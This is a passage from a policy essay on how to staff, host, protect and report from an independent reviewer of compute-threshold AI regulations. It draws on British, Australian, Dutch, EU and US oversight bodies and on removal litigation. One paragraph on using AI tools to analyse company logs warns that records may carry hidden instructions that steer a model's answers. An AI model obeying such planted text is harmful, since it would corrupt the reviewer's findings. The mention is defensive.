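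In 2025 the panel had six members, three academics and three people with careers in defence or intelligence, according to Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers*. IPCO does not advertise the positions, and members need the most intrusive level of British security vetting. The panel can legally require organisations to hand over information but has never done so. Its chair, the computer scientist Muffy Calder, prefers to rely on trust. IPCO (2026) has since reappointed her for two years.

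The panel's most demanding work so far seems to have been at MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, which had stored surveillance data unlawfully. In March 2019, IPCO sent three inspectors and one panel member, who spent five days reading documents, questioning MI5's engineers and watching a live demonstration of parts of the system (IPCO, 2019). By September, after further visits, the inspectors had spent 48 days there. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019* called the panel's support "crucial". The panel's technical expertise was valuable once the inspectors knew where to look, but Computer Weekly reports that MI5 had known about the problems for years without telling its overseers.

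Calder told Computer Weekly that inspectors may not know a technology's details, "so we can help them phrase the question", or understand the answer. A lawyer would need the same help with utilisation. However, each member is contracted for only 20 days a year, or 120 days in all, and members spend roughly a third of their time on inspections. That comes to about 40 days, which is not much for an office that carried out more than 380 inspections in 2023, even if members work more than they have to, as Calder does.

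The panel's advice also cannot bind the judges, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*. Computer Weekly understands that the Commissioner did not consult the panel before approving an order against Apple in January 2025. Apple then withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from Britain. IPCO will neither confirm nor deny that the order exists. If the report is right, the Commissioner decided a difficult question about encryption without asking the experts he had appointed to advise on such questions. A compute statute could avoid this by requiring the reviewer to consult an engineer before publishing any technical finding.

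The Netherlands gives a technical expert a vote on intrusive operations by its intelligence services. Since 2018, a three-member commission, the TIB, has had to approve many of them before they begin. At least two members must have long experience as judges, and the third seat has gone to technologists. The first was Ronald Prins, co-founder of a security company. Bert Hubert, a software developer who later held the seat, resigned in 2022 over a bill that he thought would leave the technical member too little to check.

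The technical expert in the Dutch arrangement has a vote, so they see the same files as the two judges and take part in every decision, though the judges can outvote them. An independent reviewer of legislation does not approve anything, so an expert there would have nothing to vote on. The useful part of the Dutch arrangement is that the expert sees every file, including those in which a lawyer would not have noticed a technical question.

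The EU AI Act's scientific panel is more directly connected to compute. Under its March 2025 rules, the Commission selects up to 60 members, who must be independent of AI providers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Members who believed that a provider had understated its training compute could therefore raise the matter on their own initiative. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from the provider, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

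No qualified alert appears to have been made public, so it is hard to judge how well the arrangement works. The panel also differs from an independent reviewer because its job is to help enforce the Act. Its members could report that a model exceeded 10^25 operations, while a reviewer would ask whether 10^25 was still a sensible threshold and whether the AI Office had responded properly to the alert.

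### What a lawyer found in Australia's cyber powers

A recent Australian review tested how far a legally trained reviewer can get in a technical field. A 2021 law gave the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission three new kinds of warrant. The warrants let officers alter or delete data to disrupt a crime, collect intelligence from the devices of a whole online network, or take over somebody's account. The law required the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor to review these powers before they expired.

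According to Peck's *The relevant minister* (2024), the Monitor, Jake Blight, had taught national security law and spent ten years as deputy to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security. He began with private hearings in July 2024. INSLM's *Summary of Private Hearing* notes that his staff had read the Criminal Intelligence Commission's network warrants before he questioned the agency about them. According to INSLM's *Identify, takeover and disrupt*, the rest of the process consisted of an issues paper, a discussion with academics and civil liberties groups, two days of public hearings and another private session. Blight delivered the report in July 2025.

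Blight found that the main safeguard, the system for issuing warrants, was "not fit for purpose". It came from a process more than a century old and meant for physical searches. A few members of an administrative tribunal had issued all the disruption and network warrants on top of their normal work, without relevant training or technical advice. Brookes reports in *Hacking powers handed out without safeguard, review finds* that nobody had ever refused an application. Blight also objected to the legal term "criminal network of individuals" because it wrongly implied that the police suspected everyone who used the same electronic service.

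A lawyer was well placed to find these faults because they concerned who made decisions, what those people knew and what the statute said. There were also few enough files for a small office to read them all. Figures from the Parliament of Australia show 25 new warrants and 23 extensions up to the end of 2024.

Blight also concluded that the powers had been effective, and that other warrants would probably not have worked in the same cases. The evidence for this is thinner. He had private hearings and classified reports to ministers, which presumably relied heavily on the agencies' accounts, and the warrants had led to only one known arrest. He may well be right, since many operations aimed to gather intelligence or disrupt crime rather than make arrests, and the results have to stay secret. But whether a different technique could have broken into a network is partly an engineering question,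 and he seems to have had no engineers of his own to ask.

His recommendations suggest that he noticed the gap. INSLM's *Cyber-power safeguards not fit for purpose* describes his proposed system as centred on retired judges, public interest monitors who would comment on applications, and independent technical advice. He also wanted oversight bodies, including his own office, to be able to use the technical advisers.

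The Australian Government (2025) agreed to four of his 21 recommendations, agreed to two in part and "noted" the other fifteen. It agreed that the police should keep the powers and that the Criminal Intelligence Commission should lose the power to disrupt data. It had already changed the law so that the defence could receive network-warrant evidence that might clear a defendant. But it only noted the proposals on technical advice for the judges and the Monitor, and put them into a wider reform of surveillance law that began in 2020. Parliament has since extended the warrants to September 2029, according to George Criminal Lawyers' *Federal government granted unprecedented access to your online accounts*. The Law Council of Australia objected to extending them before the government had fixed how they were issued.

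A lawyer reviewing compute rules would probably have similar success. They could discover that the agency had no engineers, that it had never challenged a developer's figure, or that its definition of a training run ignored later training, but they would be much less able to tell whether a figure was correct. The Australian example suggests that if the statute left technical staff to a later decision, the reviewer might ask for them and still not have them years later.

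### Whom to hire

The number of engineers the reviewer needs depends on how much it checks. If it examined five of the 15 companies under the September 2024 proposal each year, and each examination took 30 working days of an engineer's time, that would be 150 days. Five data-centre visits at 20 days each and four short reports at 15 days each would bring the total to 310 days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. These are guesses, but even if each task took twice as long, three engineers would be enough. A retained panel with the British panel's 120 days could do less than half of the 310 days of work.

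Engineers on the reviewer's permanent staff would remember what a company had said the year before and could go to an inspection at a day's notice. The main obstacle to hiring and keeping them is pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and the ordinary American federal pay scale stops just under $200,000. Large AI companies have advertised base salaries well above $300,000, plus shares. A statute should let the reviewer pay more than the civil service, but a public office will not match those offers, and many of its engineers will leave after a few years.

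The office can recruit from weather services, national laboratories and university supercomputing centres as well as from AI companies. These institutions also run large clusters, and their engineers know how to measure utilisation and read job logs, though they would know less about reinforcement learning than engineers from AI companies. The office could hire two or three of them permanently and keep a small panel of experts on contract for training methods, chip design and other skills it needs only a few times a year.

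Companies could also lend engineers, who would bring the most up-to-date knowledge at little cost to the office. But they would go straight back to their employer after reading its rivals' secrets, so they should not work on real company files. They could safely train the permanent staff or test the reviewer's methods on invented data.

Another option is to borrow government evaluators, such as those at the AI Security Institute, who already have clearance and know the models. But they mostly test what a model can do, and checking how much compute went into it takes different skills. They also work for a government whose policies the reviewer may criticise. This problem would be worse in the United States, which placed its AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, alongside the Bureau of Industry and Security. Because companies give the British institute access voluntarily, they might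 become more guarded if its staff also worked for a reviewer who could demand records.

Every source of experts has some conflict of interest. Former employees of AI companies may still own shares or options, and academics may depend on a cloud company for research grants or free computing time, which an ordinary declaration of financial interests could miss. Critics have said that the British panel is too close to the intelligence services. Calder rejects this, saying that members are there as experts and do not represent anyone. The office could publish each person's interests, require staff to sell shares in AI, chip and cloud companies, and keep people away from files on any company that had employed or funded them in the past two years. It should probably also keep former employees away from files on their old company's closest rivals. With only three engineers, these restrictions would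 work only if the engineers came from different organizations.

Security vetting can introduce a different bias. IPCO tried to hire Eric Kind, an expert on surveillance law, as its head of investigations. MI5 complained about his work with privacy groups, the Home Office refused him clearance, and IPCO abandoned the appointment, according to Computer Weekly. A court later found the refusal unfair. If the agency under review can influence who gets clearance, it can keep out the people most likely to criticise it. A department with no role in the compute rules should handle the vetting, and rejected candidates should be able to appeal.

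### Using AI tools on secret records

If each of 20,000 chips recorded its activity once a minute for 90 days, the log would contain about 2.6 billion readings, which ordinary software can add up. AI tools would help more with less structured tasks, such as matching records that three companies keep in different formats, or searching thousands of pages of settings for a change from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. They might let a technical staff of three do the work of a much larger one.

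But the best AI models usually run on their developers' own servers. If the reviewer used one to analyse a rival company's training logs, it would send the rival's secrets to a competitor. Using the model to check its own developer's logs would mean relying on that company's product to check the company. The reviewer could instead run a model with downloadable weights on a machine with no network connection, even if that model was less capable. Text inside the records could also contain hidden instructions that steer the model's answer, so the engineers would have to treat every company file as a possible attack.

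Britain's panel has not had to settle these questions. AI could help IPCO to detect misuse of databases, but Calder told Computer Weekly that this lies outside the panel's remit, which concerns how the agencies use AI. A compute reviewer would need written rules before the first inspection. For calculations, the tool should write a program that an engineer can read and run again, so that the published figure can always be reproduced. For searches, the engineers could plant 50 false entries in a copy of the records and count how many the tool finds. If it found only 40, it would have missed a fifth of them, and the engineers would search the important files by hand.

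## Appointment, removal, funding and host institution

Someone has to employ the reviewer's engineers, provide a locked room for their machines, and pay for both. Anyone who does one of these has some leverage over the reviewer, even if the reviewer is independent by statute.

Suppose a reviewer is about to publish a report concluding that the Commerce Department has no good evidence for its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, and the Commerce Secretary wants to stop it. Dismissing the reviewer would be quickest, if the law allows it, but would attract attention. If the reviewer's term ends in the spring, the Secretary could appoint somebody else or leave the post vacant. The department could cut the office's budget or move two of its three engineers to other work. If the office is in the department's building, officials could close the secure room for repairs. If the drafts are on the department's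 network, officials could read them and prepare a rebuttal.

Independence is therefore easier to judge in parts. Anyone can check who appoints the reviewer, how long the term lasts and whether it is renewable, who can end it early and on what grounds, who sets the budget, who employs the staff, and who controls the rooms and computers. An office can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, removing Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner mid-term generally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, but the Home Secretary decides what staff and accommodation the Commissioner needs.

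### How Britain relies on custom

British law gives the reviewer of terrorism legislation almost none of these protections. One section of the Terrorism Act 2006 requires the Home Secretary to appoint a reviewer and lay the reports before Parliament, "and that is it", as Hall put it in Counsel. The Home Secretary also decides whether to reappoint the reviewer, usually after about three years, and the Home Office pays the reviewer's fees.

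For decades ministers and officials also chose the reviewer privately. Anderson writes that Lord Carlile was offered the post early on 11 September 2001, hours before the attacks in the United States. Officials recruited Anderson himself, who took up the post in February 2011. The government switched to open competition in 2013, so people unknown to officials can now apply. Ministers still make the final choice, and they can reappoint a reviewer without a competition.

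Ministers have often tolerated critical reviewers. Viscount Colville, who reviewed the terrorism laws from 1986 to 1992, recommended in 1987 that the government not renew its power to exclude people from parts of the United Kingdom. The government kept the power, but left Colville in the post for another five years. Anderson quotes a commentator of the time who called Colville "a persistent nuisance to the Executive" and thought his successor, John Rowe, uncritical. But Rowe did not simply follow ministers, since he went on defending the exclusion power after a new Home Secretary had said he was inclined to drop it.

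This record suggests that ministers rarely punish criticism by ending an appointment, but it cannot show how many likely critics they passed over. The change from Colville to Rowe also suggests that a government can get a gentler reviewer just by waiting for a term to end.

Vacancies have caused more obvious trouble. Max Hill left the British post in October 2018 to become Director of Public Prosecutions, and the government did not appoint Hall until May 2019. Parliament passed a major counter-terrorism law while the post was vacant. In Australia, the government introduced a bill in March 2014 to abolish the Monitor as unnecessary red tape. The first Monitor's term ended that April, and although ministers dropped the bill in July, they left the post empty until December. By then Parliament had passed two large packages of security law. Australian law restricts the grounds for dismissing a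 Monitor, but this did not prevent ministers from leaving the post empty.

If a compute reviewer served three-year terms with a seven-month gap after each one, the office would be empty about a sixth of the time. American officials have recently changed compute measures about every two and a half months, so nearly three changes would occur during each gap. A statute could prevent most of this disruption by letting the reviewer stay until a successor arrives and by giving a deputy full powers in the meantime.

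Anderson's room in the Home Office let him read papers that officials would not let out of the building and get to know the people who wrote them. But officials who control a building can see who visits and which files the reviewer requests. An employee of a cloud company who wanted to complain about the Commerce Department would be unlikely to do so in its offices. A compute reviewer could keep a desk in the department for reading files, but store notes, drafts and the names of informants on computers that no department administers.

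Hall worked from his barristers' chambers. He argues that a practising barrister remains an outsider, however many secrets the government shares with them. A reviewer with another income can afford to lose the job, but in AI that income is likely to come from the industry, or from a law practice that advises chip companies on export licences. It would probably be safer to give a compute reviewer a full-time salary, a single term of five or six years and a ban on lobbying afterwards. Anderson opposed a full-time post for terrorism law, but he did not have to worry that his other clients might be subject to the rules he was reviewing.

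### The removals at the American privacy board

US law specifies the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in much more detail than British law specifies its reviewer. Congress created the board in 2004 as part of the White House, with members who served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 Congress re-established it as an independent agency with five members, Senate confirmation, six-year terms and a limit of three members from any one party. Congress also deleted the provision that members served at the president's pleasure, but added no restriction on removal.

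On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, a White House personnel official emailed two of the Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. They had two days to resign or lose their posts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Trump had nominated both men in 2018. Neither resigned, and the White House removed them. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that the White House also removed the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin, who did not join their lawsuit.

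One seat was already empty, so the dismissals left the board with one active member, the Republican Beth Williams, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*. The board needed three members for a quorum, so removing two of the four would have been enough to break it. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, noted on 3 February that the White House had given no reason for the dismissals.

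LeBlanc and Felten sued on 24 February. They alleged that the dismissals were meant only to deprive the board of a quorum and keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy.

On 21 May, Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. The statute did not expressly restrict removal, but Walton thought its design implied a restriction, because members the president could dismiss at will would be "beholden to the very authority" they were supposed to oversee (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered the government to treat both men as members and not to remove them without cause.

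The order lasted just under six weeks. On 1 July, three D.C. Circuit appeal judges suspended it in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). They reasoned that Congress must use very clear language to restrict the president's power of removal, and that it had not done so here. The Supreme Court has occasionally read such a restriction into a statute, but only for bodies that decide cases as a court does. The privacy board only analyses what the executive branch does and advises the president and Congress. The judges therefore thought the government would probably win.

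Walton's argument better explains what an oversight board needs, but the D.C. Circuit's reading fits the text more easily. Anyone drafting a compute statute should assume that courts will not supply a protection the legislature left out. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is particularly awkward for reviewers because, under it, their purely advisory role is a reason not to protect them, even though that role makes them fairly harmless to the government.

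The full appeals court refused to reconsider the suspension on 18 July. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). That decision came in June 2026, but the privacy board case was apparently still open on 13 November, when *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the dismissed members. Four days later a D.C. Circuit panel heard arguments about removals from two small government boards. *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) describes them as obscure, and the privacy board may have been one of them. No final ruling seems to have followed by early December.

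Even a victory would now leave the board without a quorum. Felten could not return, because his term expired in January 2025 and the law let him stay for at most one more year. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but if he rejoined the one member left in April 2026, the board would have only two members. The vacancies also matter abroad, because the board has a role in an agreement on moving personal data from Europe to the United States.

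### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

The case that delayed the privacy board's appeal concerned Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed. By law, the president could remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had upheld this restriction in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, and many other agencies rely on similar ones. On 29 June 2026, the Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

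The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter* reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it, including members of the Federal Trade Commission, which issues binding regulations, decides cases and sues companies in the government's name. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will. In October the Supreme Court refused to hear the case of a dismissed member of the National Labor Relations Board, leaving in place a ruling that allowed her dismissal, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Test NLRB Firing Protections After Slaughter*.

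But the justices did not fully define executive power. In a passage quoted by Ballotpedia, they accept that some offices created by Congress may not have it, and give the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as an example. On the same day, they voted five to four to keep Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in her post while she fights her dismissal. The law requires cause to remove a governor, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that ruling against her would reduce that protection to "little more than at-will employment".

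An American compute reviewer would therefore be safe from dismissal only if Congress wrote a clear restriction on removal into the statute and the courts accepted that the reviewer has no executive power. Writing the restriction is easy, but the courts' acceptance is much less certain.

A reviewer who only read government files and published reports could reasonably argue that they do not exercise executive power. According to the Congressional Research Service, the majority treated carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties as executive power, and a reviewer who gives advice does not do that. A power to demand records from cloud providers, with fines for refusing, looks more like executive power. A lawyer could reply that in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) the Supreme Court treated investigating and informing as work that Congress can give to its own committees. That argument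 is respectable, but it would be unwise to create an office that depends on it. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the reviewer to ask a judge or a congressional committee to issue each demand.

Congress could instead let a department head appoint the reviewer. The Constitution allows this for "inferior officers", whom a more senior official supervises. The Supreme Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain kinds of inferior officers, but the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* left the legal position of inferior officers unclear. The full bench of the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, has agreed to consider the dismissal of two immigration judges whom a federal board classed as inferior officers, according to Law360's *Full Fed. Circ. To Hear Immigration Judges' Firing Challenge*.

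This route would defeat its own purpose, however, because a reviewer whom the Commerce Secretary appoints and supervises is not independent of the Commerce Department. If nobody supervises the reviewer, the courts may well classify the post as a principal office, as the D.C. Circuit did with the privacy board's members because they answered only to the president. Principal officers are the easiest for the president to dismiss.

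Congress still has other ways to limit presidential control, including Senate confirmation, supermajority votes and quorum rules. The Congressional Research Service points out that a quorum rule can give the Senate some control over an agency, since senators can refuse to confirm enough members for it to act. That makes sense for an agency that regulates people, but a president who dislikes a watchdog's work gains when the watchdog cannot act. A compute office should therefore have no quorum rule. If it had several members, any one of them should be able to finish and publish a review the office had already begun.

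### A board without a statute

The Cyber Safety Review Board had even less protection. President Biden called for it in an executive order in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up the following year to investigate major cyber attacks. Its members came from government and from technology and security companies. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in April 2024 it bluntly blamed avoidable security failures at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials.

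On 20 January 2025 the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including this board, which was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies. The board never published that review. No statute gave its members terms of office that they could ask a court to enforce. The department had asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law, but Congress had not done so.

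The two boards ran into trouble within days of each other, but the privacy board's statute gave it grounds for a lawsuit, a few weeks of protection and an office that still exists in law. A future president could revive the board by nominating members, without Congress having to create it again. That is worth having, although it did not make possible the reviews that a full board would have carried out in 2025 and 2026.

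### Five possible hosts

The table compares possible hosts by the same tests, on the assumption that a new statute creates the reviewer's post but leaves the host's own rules mostly as they are.

| Host | Who appoints the reviewer, and for how long | Who can remove the reviewer | Money and staff | Rooms and secure systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department that makes the rules | Its minister or secretary, usually for a short renewable term | The same person, unless the statute limits the grounds | The department provides both | The department's own |
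| Government AI institute | Its director or a minister; no fixed term unless the statute adds one | The same people | Its parent department provides the money; technical staff already there | Already suitable for testing models |
| Stand-alone office | Head of government, perhaps after consulting the opposition or with Senate consent; fixed term | Britain or Australia could limit the grounds; an American president may be able to dismiss at will | Its own budget and staff, if the legislature funds them | It must build or borrow them |
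| US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | The Comptroller General, who has a 15-year term | The Comptroller General, whom only Congress can remove | Congress sets the budget; the GAO employs the staff | The GAO's own |
| Intelligence overseer | Its head, for a term the statute could set | Its head, who may have strong protection | Often a department; vetted staff already there | The best available for secrets |

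A reviewer inside the rule-making department would start fastest, because the officials and licence files would be close at hand. British experience shows that someone in this position can criticise ministers for decades, provided that Parliament and the press expect it. The most likely failure is that the reviewer would gradually come to see problems as officials do.

American departments also have inspectors general, who are independent by law. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about seventeen of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law requires. A judge later found this unlawful but did not reinstate them. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Nominations* shows that on 19 November 2026 senators were still considering nominees for inspector general at the Education and Interior Departments, among others. An administration that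 breaks the rules on removal may therefore face few consequences.

Hosting the reviewer in an AI institute would go furthest towards solving the staffing problem, because such an institute already employs security-cleared engineers. But the British and American institutes both depend on their governments' current priorities, and neither has its own statute. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute from AI Safety to AI Security, and the American government renamed and redirected its own. A reviewer would also find it hard to criticise a threshold that the host institute had advised on. The director would probably not need to suppress a report, because the reviewer's colleagues would know which conclusions were inconvenient and avoid them.

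With a stand-alone office, the legislature can write every protection into one law, and the public knows whom to blame for a weak report. But a government can easily weaken an office of six or seven people. It can freeze the budget, delay a clearance or leave the top post empty, as Australia's did in 2014, and few voters will notice. Fixing the budget for the reviewer's whole term would help, as would a rule that the legislature receives the reviewer's own funding request alongside the government's figure.

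The GAO has the firmest protection among the American hosts. The president nominates the Comptroller General after congressional leaders suggest names, and the Senate confirms the choice. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for specified causes. The GAO already has access to most export licensing files.

A president can choose a friendly head even when the post is protected from removal. In November 2026, the same Senate committee considered Eric Ueland's nomination as Comptroller General, along with nominees for other posts. Ueland had been a deputy director of the White House budget office, and the GAO had spent much of 2025 deciding whether the administration was unlawfully withholding money. He might prove entirely independent, but the 15-year term makes the choice unusually important. Congress can also apply pressure. In 2025, House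 members proposed cutting the GAO's budget by almost half, but the cut did not pass.

Attaching a reviewer to Congress does not always protect its head from removal by the president. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but Trump dismissed its head, Shira Perlmutter, in 2025. His administration has since asked the D.C. Circuit to let it remove her while her case continues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*. The GAO is better protected because the president has no power to remove its head.

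If the GAO hosted the reviewer, the most likely problem would be delay. Most of the GAO's work comes from congressional requests and legal mandates, so a compute review might wait behind hundreds of other audits. The GAO also issues reports in its own name, not an individual reviewer's. To keep the compute reviewer from becoming another audit team, a statute would have to provide a separate budget, a fixed term and the right to choose topics and sign reports.

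An intelligence overseer such as Britain's IPCO already has secure rooms, vetted inspectors and experience of getting secretive agencies to answer awkward questions. It would be very well suited to reviewing the classified benchmark in the June 2026 order, but less suited to reviewing customer checks at cloud companies, because its inspectors mostly deal with police and intelligence agencies. If a surveillance scandal broke, it would probably postpone its compute work first. The nearest equivalent in the United States might be the privacy board, which currently lacks a quorum.

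For the United States, the GAO looks like the best of these hosts while the reach of *Slaughter* remains unclear. Britain and Australia have no such constitutional problem, so a stand-alone reviewer there could have firm statutory protection and use the intelligence overseer's secure rooms. The European Commission would be a weak host for an AI Act review because it both enforces the 10^25 threshold and can change it.

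### When several departments write one rule

Choosing a host is harder when it is unclear which department made the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November 2026 rule, but said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. A reviewer inside Commerce would be close to the staff who process the licences but far from the officials who chose the threshold. A reviewer inside the Treasury would have the opposite problem.

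British law has handled a simple version of this. The Treasury was responsible for freezing terrorists' assets and the Home Office for most other terrorism powers, so separate Acts required each of them to appoint a reviewer, and both appointed Anderson. That worked because each department had its own statute. It would work less well for a single rule written by three departments, since each could tell the reviewer that another department had the important papers.

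Any host would have difficulty obtaining the National Security Council's papers, because presidents guard the advice they receive from their staff. In 2002 the GAO lost a lawsuit over the records of an energy task force led by Vice President Cheney, because a judge ruled that the Comptroller General had no standing to sue. Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue in 2017, but the president can still block some requests.

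A compute statute should therefore give the reviewer the same powers over a rule whichever department wrote it. For each measure, the government would have to name one senior official to collect the papers from every department involved and tell the reviewer in writing if any department refused. None of those departments should appoint the reviewer or fund the office. If the White House would not release the advice behind the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, the reviewer could ask for a statement of the evidence and calculations, without the advisers' names or recommendations. If the White House refused that too, the reviewer could publish the refusal.

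## Reporting to legislatures and the duty to respond

A reviewer's power to publish means little if someone else decides when a report comes out. In Britain and Australia, the reviewer gives each formal report to a minister, who presents it to parliament (called "laying" the report in Britain and "tabling" it in Australia). The public cannot read the report until then, and the minister may run the department it criticises.

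### How a British report reaches Parliament

Section 63 of the *National Security Act 2023* sets out the procedure for the laws on espionage and other state threats. As the section stood when it took effect in December 2023, the reviewer must review each calendar year and send the Secretary of State a report "as soon as reasonably practicable". The Secretary of State must then lay it before Parliament. Before doing so, and after consulting the reviewer, the minister may remove anything whose publication they think would be contrary to the public interest or would prejudice:

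- national security;
- the prevention or detection of crime;
- the economic well-being of the United Kingdom; or
- the continued work of any public authority whose activities the reviewer examines.

The minister has to tell Parliament whether they removed anything from the report, but not how much or why. The reviewer cannot veto a cut. Section 63 sets no deadline for laying the report and does not require the government to reply to it.

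The last two grounds could cause trouble in a compute statute. If a report showed that a threshold drives data centres abroad, a minister might argue that the report would harm the economy. If a report revealed that the agency lacks engineers, the agency might argue that the report would hamper its work, because developers would realise that nobody could check their figures. The agency would have a point, but legislators need to know about such weaknesses. The list also omits trade secrets, which a compute report is very likely to contain.

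In Australia, the reviewer decides what to redact. Under the Monitor's Act in the Federal Register of Legislation (2021), the Monitor writes a second, declassified version of any report that contains secrets, and may consult the responsible ministers about what to leave out. This would suit compute rules better, since the department that chose a threshold could not edit the criticism of it. But a reviewer can misjudge what is dangerous to publish, particularly when several details that are harmless separately reveal a secret together. A statute could give the agency ten working days to object to specific passages and let a judge settle any dispute.

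The check need not take long. Anderson wrote in 2014 that his reports had always come out within three weeks of delivery, which gave officials time to look for secrets, brief ministers and print copies, though he once had to remind the government of its promise to Parliament to act promptly.

### The Australian report that waited 145 days

Bret Walker, the first Australian Monitor, recommended in his second report on 20 December 2012 that Parliament repeal control orders, preventative detention orders and the domestic intelligence agency's power to detain people for questioning. The government tabled the report on budget day, 14 May 2013. The attorney-general called it "important and detailed" in a statement that Asia Pacific Security Magazine (2013) reprinted, but critics accused the prime minister, Julia Gillard, of choosing that day so the report would get little attention.

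The delay was legal because the Act gave ministers 15 sitting days to table a report, and the Australian Parliament took 145 calendar days, between December and May, to sit that many times. Blackbourn's *Monitoring…but govt fails to hear* reports that governments of both main parties tabled Walker's first three annual reports, each on the last permitted day. The United States has recently changed its compute measures so often that a report delayed by 145 days could be nearly two changes out of date.

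The 2025 amendments in the Federal Register of Legislation (2025) set a limit of 15 sitting days or 30 calendar days, whichever ends sooner, for tabling the Monitor's special reports and reviews required by law. Reviews that the prime minister or attorney-general requests apparently keep the old limit. INSLM, the Monitor's office, says on its website that ministers generally table reports at or near the end of the period because the government needs time to consider them.

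Walker also got no answer. In November 2013 he complained of "no apparent response" to any of his 21 recommendations. A new government had taken office that September, which may explain part of the silence, but the previous government had held the report for more than eight months. Australian law did not require either government to reply, and the 2025 amendments did not add such a duty.

### Replies that decide nothing

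Governments have since answered more reliably, though often slowly.

| Report | Public | Government reply |
|---|---|---|
| British terrorism laws in 2011 | June 2012 | March 2013, about nine months later |
| Australian Monitor's second report | 14 May 2013 | None apparent by November 2013 |
| British terrorism laws in 2023 | 15 July 2025 | 11 December 2025, about five months later |
| Australian police cyber powers | 1 September 2025 | 10 February 2026, about five months later |
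| British state-threats laws in 2024 | 16 December 2025 | The same day |
| Australian espionage laws | 23 July 2026 | None by August 2026 |

The Home Office's March 2013 reply to a 140-page report was nine pages long. The Treasury, by contrast, always answered Anderson within weeks. *Terrorism Legislation* (Mahmood, 2025), the Home Secretary's statement to Parliament in December 2025, presented the reply to the report on 2023, although no law required one.

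The quickest reply in the table shows that speed is not enough. Hall's first report on state-threats law recommended publishing official statistics, extending independent visits to people in custody, and protecting protest near sensitive sites. The Home Office replied with *The Government Response to the Annual Report* (2025), a two-page letter from the security minister. He called the recommendations "well-considered" and in line with the government's commitment to transparency. He did not say whether he accepted them, so a reader could not tell whether the Home Office would publish the statistics.

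The Australian reply on cyber powers is much better organised because it answers the recommendations one at a time. It is dated November 2025, but according to INSLM the government tabled it only on 10 February 2026. Even so, the Monitor, Jake Blight, called the response prompt.

The number of recommendations the Australian Government agreed to in that reply overstates how much of Blight's advice it accepted. Blight had recommended that the agencies keep most of their powers on condition that the government change how officials issue the warrants. All four recommendations that the government listed as agreed came with this condition, but it "agreed" only to keep the powers and "noted" the changes. It deferred the changes to the wider surveillance reform, which was originally supposed to take two years.

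Even after a government accepts a recommendation, putting it into law can take a long time. The Australian government responded to Blight's review of secrecy offences on 27 November 2024 (Dreyfus, 2024, *Government response to the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor's Secrecy Review*). Blight later told LSJ Online, an Australian legal magazine, that ministers had accepted his advice not to let a security classification define a crime. But the bill to implement this was still before Parliament in mid-2026, about twenty months after the response. In the same interview, Blight said he was waiting for a response to the 20 recommendations in his espionage report and hoped to get one before his term ended in November.

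### How legislators used Anderson's evidence

A reviewer can also report directly to legislators. Anderson's work on secret evidence fell outside his statutory duties, and he presented it in written evidence and committee hearings instead of a report to a minister. The government published its proposals in October 2011. On 26 January 2012 he publicly told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that officials' briefings were not enough. By 19 March he had read the seven case files and sent the committee his conclusions. He thought his public comments had "galvanised" the government.

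He later went to Washington to ask American officials whether they really were nervous about sharing intelligence, and the committee questioned him on what he had learned. He counted 87 references to his evidence in the debates on the bill, made by 14 MPs and 17 members of the House of Lords. About half concerned classified matters, and the rest concerned his opinions on policy. He admits that many of those opinions came from practising lawyers and academics.

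The 87 references are good evidence that legislators used Anderson's work, but weaker evidence that he changed the law. His conclusions on the secret material mostly helped the government, while his view that judges should control the procedure helped its critics, so both sides had reasons to quote him. The joint committee and the opposition also wanted judges to have that control, and the government had lost votes on the bill. A minister said that Anderson had been influential in persuading the government to change its position on several issues. That statement is stronger evidence of his influence than the number of references, though ministers often give generous credit to people whose advice they have just taken.

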